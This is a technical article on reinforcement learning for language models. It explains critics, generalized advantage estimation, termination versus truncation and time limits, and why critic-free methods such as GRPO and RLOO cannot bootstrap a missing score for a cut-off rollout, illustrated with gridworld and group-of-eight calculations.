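# Why GRPO and other critic-free methods cannot bootstrap from an interrupted rollout

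## Returns, baselines and critics in the training of language models

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes the choices behind good attempts more likely. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from any point in an attempt. GRPO and its many descendants have no critic, so they are called critic-free methods.

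Whether a training method has a critic matters when an answer stops before it is finished. Training runs cap the length of answers, tools time out, and operators stop agents in the middle of a task. The interrupted attempt has no score, though it might have earned one a thousand tokens later. A method with a critic can use the critic's prediction in place of the missing score, which is called bootstrapping. A critic-free method has no prediction to use. The terms needed to state this exactly come from reinforcement learning, and most of them are older than language models.

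### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *VAPO* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a task in which an agent acts step by step. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The state and action together determine the next state, which is the old state with the new token appended. The process ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the rule for choosing actions, is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

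A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt until the response ends or is cut off. Each step can carry a reward $r_t$, and the return is the total reward that the rollout collects. For language models the reward usually comes only at the end. For example, a program checks the final answer to a maths problem and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, but the common practice with language models, which *VAPO* follows, is to set $\gamma = 1$. The return of a maths answer is then the same 1 or 0 when computed from any token, and training has to derive an adjustment for every token of a 5,000-token solution from that single number.

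### The policy gradient and the baseline

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected return rises. For each token in a rollout, one computes the change in weights that would make that token more likely, multiplies it by a measure of how well things went, and adds up the results. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it as

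$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change that favours the token, $\Psi_t$ is the multiplier, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts. The simplest multiplier is the return itself, which gives the algorithm REINFORCE. Its updates are right on average. Any one batch of rollouts, though, may point a long way from the true direction.

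Subtracting a baseline from the return removes much of this noise. Suppose a model has one weight and chooses between two answers, A and B, each with probability 0.5. Raising the weight makes A more likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the return is 11 for A and 10 for B, sampling A gives an update of 0.5 × 11 = +5.5, and sampling B gives −0.5 × 10 = −5. The average is +0.25, a slight push towards A, but each update is about twenty times as large. With a baseline of 10.5, A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25. Both updates now equal the original average, so the baseline has removed all the noise in this small example.

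The average survives because probabilities always sum to one. A baseline $b$ contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

to the expected update, provided that $b$ does not depend on the action. Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the baseline may be any function of the states and actions that came before $a_t$. What, then, is a good baseline? *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) names the expected reward for the prompt as the choice that minimises the variance. Schulman's group claims only that subtracting the expected return gives almost the lowest possible variance, which is the safer statement.

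Gradient noise is a bigger concern for long answers than for short ones. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain policy gradient has an upper bound proportional to the number of steps.

### Values, advantages and one-step errors

The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the current policy carries on from there. When the only reward is a final 1 or 0 and $\gamma = 1$, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that it will turn out correct, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, point out. A companion quantity, $Q(s, a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage is the difference:

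$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

A token has a positive advantage when it leads to better results than the policy gets on average from that point. The policy gradient makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Nobody has the true $V$ for a language model. A critic is a network that approximates it, and the basic quantity one can compute from a critic is the one-step error

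$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With no reward yet and $\gamma = 1$, $\delta_t$ is the change in predicted value after one token. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the error is +0.10, which suggests that the token was a good one. The formula bootstraps because it uses $V(s_{t+1})$ in place of all the reward still to come. An exact critic would make $\delta_t$ an unbiased estimate of the advantage, but a flawed critic introduces bias that more samples can't remove.

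Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), the method that gives the paper by Schulman and colleagues its title, adds up the errors from step $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate leans on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first error remains, so there is little noise and complete dependence on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\gamma = 1$ as well, the errors all count equally and the predictions in the middle cancel. Take a short stretch of an answer in which the critic's values run 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, after which the model writes its last token and earns a reward of 1. The value after the end is 0. The errors are +0.10, +0.05 and 1 + 0 − 0.75 = +0.25, and their sum is 0.40, which is 1 − 0.60. The same happens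 at any length. Each intermediate value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving

$$\hat{A}_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ on. In this form the critic supplies a baseline and nothing else, so the expected update is correct even if the critic is badly wrong. The price is the noise of the full return, and values of $\lambda$ below 1 give up some correctness to lower it.

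### PPO and the cost of a critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known method that learns a critic beside the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences. In each round, the current policy produces rollouts, the critic assigns a value to each state, and GAE turns rewards and values into advantages. The policy then takes several gradient steps on the same data. To keep those steps from changing the policy too much, PPO removes any gain from pushing the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The critic is trained by regression to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and a target, which can be the return that the rollout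 earned from that state onward.

The critic for a language model is normally another language model. *T1* (2026), which trains a command-line agent, uses a critic with the same architecture as the policy, except that its final part outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Both networks have 122 billion parameters, and they run alternately on the same hardware. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that one pass of a critic over a finished rollout yields a value for every prefix. But the critic must be trained throughout, because the policy whose returns it predicts keeps changing.

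Li and colleagues measured the critic's overhead with a model of 4 billion parameters. Training a network takes 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a critic of the same size adds about 64 gigabytes, spread over eight processors. Each PPO step lasted 582 seconds, of which updating the critic took 151, computing the values took 38, and updating the policy took 160. The critic therefore accounted for just under a third of the time, though its share would be smaller in runs that spend longer generating rollouts. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a 20% saving in peak memory from using smaller critics, but a single small critic did worse than a full-sized one, and the method needed several together.

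Many groups have decided that a critic is not worth the resources it needs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, cites the memory and computation a value model requires as one reason for using GRPO, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes critic-free methods as the default. Critics are also hard to train well on long answers. But the case against them is weaker than their disappearance might suggest. In comparisons by Wei and colleagues on command-line tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts the methods tied, and GRPO needed 18–29% less computation. These figures come from one training run per setting. The critics also had access to the grading tests, which the policy could not see, so an ordinary critic might well help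 less.

### Termination and truncation

A rollout can stop through termination or truncation. Termination is a real end of the task, after which no further reward is possible, such as when the model emits its end-of-sequence token or a simulated robot falls over. Truncation is a stop imposed on an unfinished rollout, such as by a length cap or a timeout. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning environments, paraphrases truncation as "The episode could keep going, but we ran out of time". The library reports the two events separately, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do.

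Whether an episode ends by termination or truncation changes what an agent learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line so fast that it would hit the wall a second later, because nothing after the finish counts. If the finish is a truncation, training treats the race as continuing, so the car does better to cross more slowly and under control. Which behaviour is right depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only of the training set-up. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines this question for simulated control tasks.

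When computing returns, termination and truncation differ in the value assigned to the state after the last step. This value is 0 if the rollout terminated, but if it was truncated, the value is the critic's estimate for the state where the rollout stopped. The return then still includes the continuation value, which is the return expected if the rollout could go on. Zehnder (2026) notes in *rl-triton*, a library for computing advantages, that the next value in memory after a truncated step belongs to a different episode, so the user must supply the correct value separately.

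Let a rollout stop at state $s_l$ with no reward so far, and let $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. The advantage at an earlier step $t$ is then

$$\hat{A}_t = -V(s_t) \ \text{ after a termination}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = V(s_l) - V(s_t) \ \text{ after a truncation.}$$

Suppose the stretch of answer above is cut off just before its last token, with $V(s_t) = 0.6$ and $V(s_l) = 0.75$. If the cutoff is counted as a truncation, the two errors remain +0.10 and +0.05, and their sum is $V(s_l) - V(s_t) = +0.15$. If it is counted as a termination, the first error is unchanged, but the second becomes 0 + 0 − 0.70 = −0.70, and the sum falls to $-V(s_t) = -0.60$. Training therefore makes the same tokens more likely when the cutoff is counted as a truncation and less likely when it is counted as a termination.

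PPO could handle such cases from the start, because Schulman and colleagues designed it to learn from fixed-length segments much shorter than an episode. Its advantage formula ends with the critic's value for the last state of the segment. In a completed rollout with $\lambda = 1$, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but do not change the expected update. In a truncated rollout, $V(s_l)$ replaces a return that nobody observed, so any error in it becomes an error in the advantage. If the true chance of success at $s_l$ were 0.55 instead of the estimated 0.75, the correct advantage (taking $V(s_t) = 0.6$ as accurate) would be −0.05, and the bootstrapped +0.15 would have the wrong sign.

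Li and colleagues tested such predictions on half-written answers. They cut 1,024 rollouts on maths problems at various lengths and measured how often their critic gave a higher value to a prefix from a rollout that ended in a correct answer than to one from a rollout that ended in a wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%. Across all problems the rate was already about 96% after 256 tokens, mostly because the critic separated easy problems from hard ones. Among attempts at the same problem it was 48% after 512 tokens, which is no better than chance, 60% after 1,024 and 84% after 4,096. These same-problem figures are more relevant to a cut-off, since $V(s_l) - V(s_t)$ compares two points in one attempt and the difficulty of the problem largely cancels out. For an answer stopped very early, the value from even this well-trained critic was therefore little more than an estimate of how hard the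 question was.

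## Time limits in simulated control tasks: how a critic repairs a cut-off

Researchers who train simulated robots faced the problem of unfinished rollouts well before it arose with language models. A robot that has learned to walk could keep walking indefinitely, so the training program stops it after a fixed number of steps and restarts it from a new position. In 2017, Pardo and colleagues pointed out that people commonly recorded such a stop as though the robot had fallen over. They argued that if the time limit is part of the task, the agent's input should include the time remaining, but if the limit exists only for training, the learner should bootstrap from the state where the rollout stopped.

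### Limits that belong to the task

Suppose a robot has 300 steps in which to cover as much ground as it can. Nothing after step 300 counts, so the cut-off is a real end and 0 is the correct value for what follows. But the best action now depends on how many steps are left. Pardo and colleagues show this with a two-state task. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 per step. With three steps, jumping at once earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, never jumping earns 0, and jumping on the last step earns 1. An agent that can't tell how many steps are left has to follow the same rule every time it is in A, and the best such rule is never to jump.

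A critic without a clock has a related problem. If a state comes up on the last step, the critic's training target is the reward alone. If the same state comes up earlier, the target also includes the value of the next state. The critic can't tell the two occasions apart and settles on an average that is wrong for both. The remedy is to make the remaining time part of the state. With a limit of $T$ steps, the target $y$ after a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$ is then

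$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at any end, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s',\, T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the critic's estimate. The paper's name for this is time-awareness, and in PPO it takes one extra input, a number that tracks the time left.

Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without this input on 19 simulated control tasks and found that it learned better and more steadily with the input. The gap often opened late in training. On some tasks, standard PPO kept pace at first and then levelled off, because a robot that falls less often runs into the time limit more often. With $\gamma = 1$, standard PPO often diverged. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot and a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end so that the fall added some distance.

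### Limits that exist only for training

Hopper's final leap is the right move if the run really ends at step 300. It is a bad habit if the robot should keep hopping. Yet short rollouts are useful even for a task with no natural end, since frequent restarts show the learner more varied situations than one long run would. For such a task, the value of a state has two parts:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_{t:T} + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, v(S_T)\,\big]$$

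Here $G_{t:T}$ is the discounted reward collected up to the limit, and $v(S_T)$ is the continuation value. Treating the limit as the real end of the episode drops the second term. Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the term and uses the critic's estimate of $v(S_T)$.

Their gridworld experiment makes the difference easy to compute. The grid has a goal worth 50 points in the top-right corner and another worth 20 in the bottom-left. The agent loses 1 point for each move and none for standing still. An episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps, or sooner if the agent reaches a goal. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Its table of estimated returns for each action in each cell serves as the critic.

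Take first the standard learner, which treats the timeout as an end and has no clock. Entering the large goal from the next cell is worth 50 − 1 = 49. From a cell that touches neither goal, a third of all moves fall on the last step of an episode, and for these the target is just −1. The value of such a cell is therefore

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-1 + 0.99\, v(s')\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66\, v(s')$$

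where $s'$ is the best neighbouring cell. With bootstrapping at the limit, every move has the same target and the formula becomes $v(s) = -1 + 0.99\, v(s')$. Working outwards from the large goal gives the values below. The last row is for a time-aware learner with all three steps left and the small goal out of reach.

| Moves from the 50-point goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout treated as an end, no clock | 49 | 31.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
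| Bootstrapping at the timeout | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.1 |
| Timeout treated as an end, with clock | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |

At four moves, the standard learner's value of 12.0 is wrong for either task. If the time limit is real, the goal is out of reach and the right value is 0. If it is only for training, the right value is 44.6. The standard agent also behaves wrongly in both cases. It always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has no time to get there, whereas the time-aware agent stands still when no goal is within reach.

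The agent with bootstrapping heads for the 50-point goal from anywhere on the grid. From a cell next to the small goal, stepping in is worth 20 − 1 = 19. Without bootstrapping, the large goal is worth less than that from four moves away. With bootstrapping, it remains the better choice from up to 23 moves away, even though no training episode lasted more than three moves. The agent learns the long route by combining short ones. An episode that stops one move from the large goal passes back the value of 49 that other episodes, started nearer the goal, have already established. This only works if those other episodes exist, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states. They also note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions.

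### Results with PPO

Pardo and colleagues made a small change to PPO. They removed the wrapper that reported time limits as terminations, and changed the advantage calculation to use the critic's value for the last state whenever a rollout stops without reaching a terminal state. They then trained Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d on 300-step episodes and evaluated them on episodes of up to a million steps. PPO with this bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, which they also trained at the usual limit of 1,000 steps.

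A third task, InfiniteCubePusher, has no end. A ball earns 1 point for pushing a cube to a target, which then moves somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and evaluation episodes lasted 1,000. The paper describes the advantage of bootstrapping on this task as drastic.

The results are learning curves over ten random seeds, with no table of final scores. The Hopper and Walker2d scores are discounted sums, and with a discount factor of 0.99 about 95% of the weight falls on the first 300 steps, so a million-step evaluation scored this way is a weaker test of endurance than its length suggests. Better evidence of endurance is that a Hopper trained with bootstrapping on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

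Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found the same effect in *Learning to Locomote*, using a different physics simulator and TD3, which also learns a critic. Over ten runs per setting, bootstrapping at the time limit improved performance significantly, most of all on Ant and HalfCheetah. Those two robots reach the limit more readily, so how the limit is handled should matter most for them.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) give the most useful figure for the size of the effect in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, in episodes of at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions. Because the robots had no clock, a critic could not predict a timeout, though it could learn to predict a fall from the robot's posture and the terrain.

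Suppose a robot earns 1 point at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in Rudin and colleagues' work. Walking forever is then worth 100 points. If the timeout counts as an end, the return is 1 point from the last step and about 40 from 50 steps earlier, even though the robot may be in the same posture. The critic has to fit all of these returns with one prediction. Rudin and colleagues fixed this by adding the critic's estimate of the future return to the reward at a timeout.

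Rudin and colleagues trained with and without this fix, on flat and rough ground. The fix lowered the critic's loss (its prediction error in training) and raised total reward by about 10 to 20% on both kinds of ground. In this setting, training could still succeed without it. They also explain how other implementations could ignore the issue, often by assuming that episodes never time out or do so only on the last step of a batch. Their own batches held about 24 steps per robot, so one episode spanned some 40 updates and timeouts could occur anywhere in a batch.

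These experiments are between five and nine years old, and most of them reward the robot at nearly every step. By the time of a cut-off, the critic has already learned from many rewards like the missing ones. A half-written maths answer, however, receives all of its reward after the cut-off. The robot results support the principle, but the 10 to 20% figure doesn't indicate how much bootstrapping would help on text.

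Another remedy, which needs no prediction at the cut-off, is to let the rollout run past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends episodes until the missing reward is negligible. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, running $n$ extra steps leaves at most $r_{\max}\gamma^{n}/(1-\gamma)$ unobserved. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 extra steps bring that below 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, the bound is infinite however many steps are added.

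### The distinction in current software

For years Gym, the standard software, made this mistake easy. It reported the end of an episode with a single flag, `done`, and recorded the reason separately, where many programmers overlooked it. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, the organisation behind Gym's successor, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular algorithm that bootstraps, handled the difference between termination and a cut-off correctly in July 2022. Gym 0.26 replaced the flag with two, `terminated` and `truncated`. A learner's code can then be corrected by changing one word. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* multiplies the next state's value by (1 − terminated) where older code used (1 − done). According to the same guide, a time limit that belongs to the task counts as a termination,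 and the observation should include the remaining time.

Recent libraries build the distinction into the arithmetic. In rl-triton, released in August 2026, Zehnder computes GAE backwards from the end of the stored data as

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1 - d^{\text{term}}_t)\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + \gamma\lambda\,(1 - d_t)\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The flag $d^{\text{term}}_t$ is 1 only when the episode really ends, and it removes the next state's value. The flag $d_t$ is 1 when the episode stops for any reason, and it keeps the advantages of the next episode in memory out of this episode's sum. After a truncation, the sum therefore stops but still includes the continuation value, where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value the user supplies.

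*Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026), another new library, also requires separate signals for termination and truncation. Because its environments restart automatically, it saves the last observation of the old episode so that the critic evaluates the right state. But PufferLib, a fast competitor, has only a single `done` flag, so Zehnder could not compare truncated episodes against it.

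### Deciding which kind of limit applies

The correct flag for any interrupted rollout depends on whether the model will face the same limit in use or the limit is only a training convenience, which no library can detect. For example, a model may be trained with a cap of 16,000 tokens. If the finished product has the same cap, an answer that runs past it is useless to the user, so a return of 0 is accurate. If the product allows 32,000 tokens, some of the answers cut off in training would have been correct in use, and a return of 0 undervalues those answers.

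The two cases also place different demands on the training method. If the limit is real, the agent needs time-awareness, which does not require a critic. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies, and a language model can, at least in principle, work out the elapsed length from its state, which is the whole text so far. If the cap varies, the prompt would have to include it. If the limit exists only for training, the method needs an estimate of $v(S_T)$. REINFORCE and other methods that learn only from complete returns never copy a value from one state to another, so they avoid the false values in the first row of the gridworld table but have no estimate to replace the missing return.

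## GRPO on a group with cut-off answers: why there is nothing to bootstrap from

GRPO learns only from complete returns. It is REINFORCE with a baseline computed from several answers to the same prompt, plus PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. When one of those answers hits the length cap, the training code has to fill in the missing score by some fixed rule. The filled-in score can turn a deserved reward into a penalty, as an example with a group of eight answers shows.

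### The algorithm

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters. For each question $q$, the current model samples $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$. A reward model, which is a separate network trained to grade answers, gives each one a score $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its score relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

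Every token of answer $i$ receives this same $\hat{A}_i$. Training then changes the policy to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers:

$$\text{clipped}\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the clipping is the same as in PPO. The last term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from a fixed reference model. PPO for language models usually subtracts that penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO moves it into the objective, so the advantage depends only on the scores.

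The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question, capped each at 1,024 tokens, and made one update per batch. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because a second large network takes substantial memory and compute, and because usually only the last token gets a score, which may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The paper treats the critic as a baseline for reducing noise. The group mean works well as that baseline, but it does not replace the critic's value at a cut-off. Lambert's course on implementing these algorithms (*Lecture 4*) says that GRPO removes PPO's value network, its loss, its initialisation and the GAE computation. His code calculates advantages from the table of final rewards alone.

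*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that training should ignore half-written answers and treat the whole answer as one action, because only full answers earn a true reward. In its PPO experiments on human-preference data, reward fell steadily as GAE's $\lambda$ was lowered from 1, so relying more on the critic made training worse. This is good evidence against bootstrapping when the real reward is available. It has little bearing on an answer that stopped before its reward arrived, because at $\lambda = 1$ the estimate needs either that reward or a value to put in its place.

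### Scoring each step instead of the final answer

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores every reasoning step. The algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Tokens in the same answer can therefore have different advantages, and a cut-off answer keeps credit for the steps it completed.

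GRPO's sum of step scores has no term for steps the model never wrote. Since normalised scores average zero across the group, leaving a step out is equivalent to assuming it would have scored the average. Suppose the model has written two steps, each one standard deviation above average, when it reaches the length cap. Tokens in the first step get +2 and those in the second get +1. Two more steps of the same quality would have raised these to +4 and +3, if the group's mean and standard deviation stayed the same. GRPO doesn't use the process reward model's latest score to estimate the final result, though one could try this, since the reward model scores unfinished text.

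### Why the return has to be complete

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient. In this derivation, when the only reward is a final score and $\gamma = 1$, the mean of the group's scores estimates $V(s_0)$, the value of the prompt before the model has written anything. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) interprets the mean the same way and identifies GRPO with the $\lambda = 1$ form of GAE. PPO's advantage in that form is $R - V(s_t)$, with a different baseline at each token, while GRPO's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is $R - V(s_0)$ for every token.

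No other quantity in GRPO predicts reward from a half-written answer. The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the drift penalty depend on the text so far, but they only compare how likely a token is under different versions of the model.

Bootstrapping after a cut-off at state $s_l$ would require the difference $V(s_l) - V(s_t)$. GRPO has only one value, $V(s_0)$, for every state in the rollout, so the difference becomes $V(s_0) - V(s_0) = 0$, which contains no information about the answer. Mishra and colleagues write that GRPO cannot take the bootstrapping step because it has no value function. They add that this does no harm in single-turn generation, where bootstrapping is unnecessary, but that is true only if every answer finishes. A maths solution that reaches the length cap lacks the same term as an agent stopped between turns.

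GRPO subtracts the value of the prompt rather than the value of the current state, which adds noise to the update but does not bias it. Rewards already received and the value of the prompt are both fixed before the next action, so they act as part of a baseline and contribute nothing to the expected update. Mishra and colleagues also claim that this subtraction makes GRPO increasingly biased over many turns, which overstates the problem. A missing return is more serious because the reward that would have followed depends on the tokens the model chose, so replacing it with a constant changes the expected update.

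The estimator therefore needs a complete return for each answer, and when one is missing, the training code must supply a number. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* scores every sampled output and has no separate branch for one that stopped early. If the scorer is a program that checks the final answer, an output cut off before that point normally scores 0. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make rollouts more efficient and concludes that any method that stops them early must specify how an incomplete one contributes to learning. *SCoPE VLM* (2025), which trains a model to navigate long documents, adds a projected future return to the reward of an incomplete trajectory. It calculates this projection using only the current group of samples, and the projection is typically lower than what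 a completed trajectory receives.

One missing score affects the whole group, because every score enters the mean and the standard deviation. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) points out that training therefore can't compute these statistics until the slowest rollout has finished. The longest answers delay all the others, so engineers have a strong reason to cut long answers off.

The need for complete returns also shows up outside language models. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free baselines on five classical control tasks, with ten random seeds per setting. PPO could update after segments of 128 steps, while the critic-free methods had to collect rollouts of the full episode length. PPO did substantially better on every task except CartPole, a short balancing task. On HalfCheetah, the one task without early termination, no critic-free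 method learned with $\gamma = 1$.

These results fit the argument but don't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 in the main comparison, and GRPO's groups were made up of parallel episodes that did not share a prompt or an exact starting state. The critic also gave PPO a better baseline at every step, which would have helped even if every episode had finished.

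### The same gap in RLOO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

RLOO leaves each answer out of its own baseline, which makes the baseline independent of that answer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this keeps the gradient exactly unbiased. GRPO's mean includes the answer's own score. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that, without the division by the standard deviation, this only scales the advantage. For a group of $G$ answers, GRPO's advantage is always $(G-1)/G$ times RLOO's, or 7/8 with eight answers.

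Ahmadian and colleagues describe the leave-one-out average as "akin to a parameter-free value-function". The average resembles a value function only at the prompt, because it uses only the final scores of other answers. For a cut-off answer, the calculation would fail even if the average were a perfect baseline, because the answer's own score, $r_i$, is missing.

### A group of eight

A model samples eight answers to one maths problem, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Four are right, two are wrong, and two hit the length cap before giving a final answer. If the cut-off answers score 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The right answers each get an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$. The wrong answers and the cut-off answers all get −1, and training uses that same value to make every token in them less likely.

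Now suppose that each of the cut-off answers, if allowed to continue, would have had a 75% chance of being right. Their continuation value is 0.75, and using it in place of the missing score gives a total of $4 + 0 + 1.5 = 5.5$ and a mean of 0.6875. The standard deviation is about 0.41. The cut-off answers then have an advantage of

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.6875}{0.41} \approx +0.15$$

and the right and wrong answers get +0.76 and −1.68. The tokens that training was suppressing at full strength deserved mild encouragement. Scoring the cut-offs as 0 also distorts the finished answers, since it gives the right ones more credit than they deserve and the wrong ones too little blame.

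The size and direction of the error depend on the continuation value. The table gives the advantages for several continuation values, assuming both cut-off answers have the same one.

| True continuation value | Group mean | Right answers | Wrong answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | +0.98 | −1.26 | −0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
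| 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | +0.76 | −1.68 | +0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

GRPO with zero-scored cut-offs always uses the first row. The sign for the cut-off answers is wrong whenever their continuation value exceeds two-thirds, which is the success rate among the six finished answers. More generally, let $m$ answers finish with average score $\bar{r}_f$, and let the remaining $k$ have continuation value $c$. Before scaling, the advantage of a cut-off answer is

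$$c - \frac{m\,\bar{r}_f + k\,c}{m + k} = \frac{m}{m+k}\,\big(c - \bar{r}_f\big)$$

which is positive exactly when $c > \bar{r}_f$. The 0.75 is an assumption for illustration. Long answers may well be going badly, and if their continuation value is only 0.25 a score of 0 gets the sign right but makes the penalty too large. The trouble is that GRPO gives the same −1 in either case.

The sign of an advantage does not depend on how an implementation scales it. *Li$^{2}$SAO* uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ and would turn the ±1 into ±0.94. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a popular open-source implementation with an option to skip dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, scoring a cut-off answer at its continuation value of 0.75 gives it an advantage of +0.06, and scoring it 0 gives −0.50. RLOO multiplies both figures by 8/7,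 giving +0.07 and −0.57.

### Filling in the group mean

The group contains some evidence about the missing scores, because all eight answers respond to the same problem and four of the six that finished were right. If the final scores are the only information available, the natural guess for a cut-off answer is the mean score of the finished answers, 0.67. With this guess, shown in the fourth row of the table, the group mean stays at 0.67 and the cut-off answers get an advantage of zero.

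An advantage of zero means that the scores do not push the answer's tokens in either direction. This is almost the same as masking, which leaves the answer out of the loss. Without the two cut-off answers, the other six would have a mean score of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which gives advantages of +0.71 for right answers and −1.41 for wrong ones. With the mean filled in for the cut-off answers, the advantages are +0.82 and −1.63. Both are larger in magnitude by a factor of $\sqrt{8/6} \approx 1.15$, because two extra scores at the mean reduce the standard deviation without changing the mean. If the loss is divided by eight answers instead of six, the overall factor becomes $\sqrt{6/8} \approx 0.87$. The direction of the update from the scores is the same in either case.

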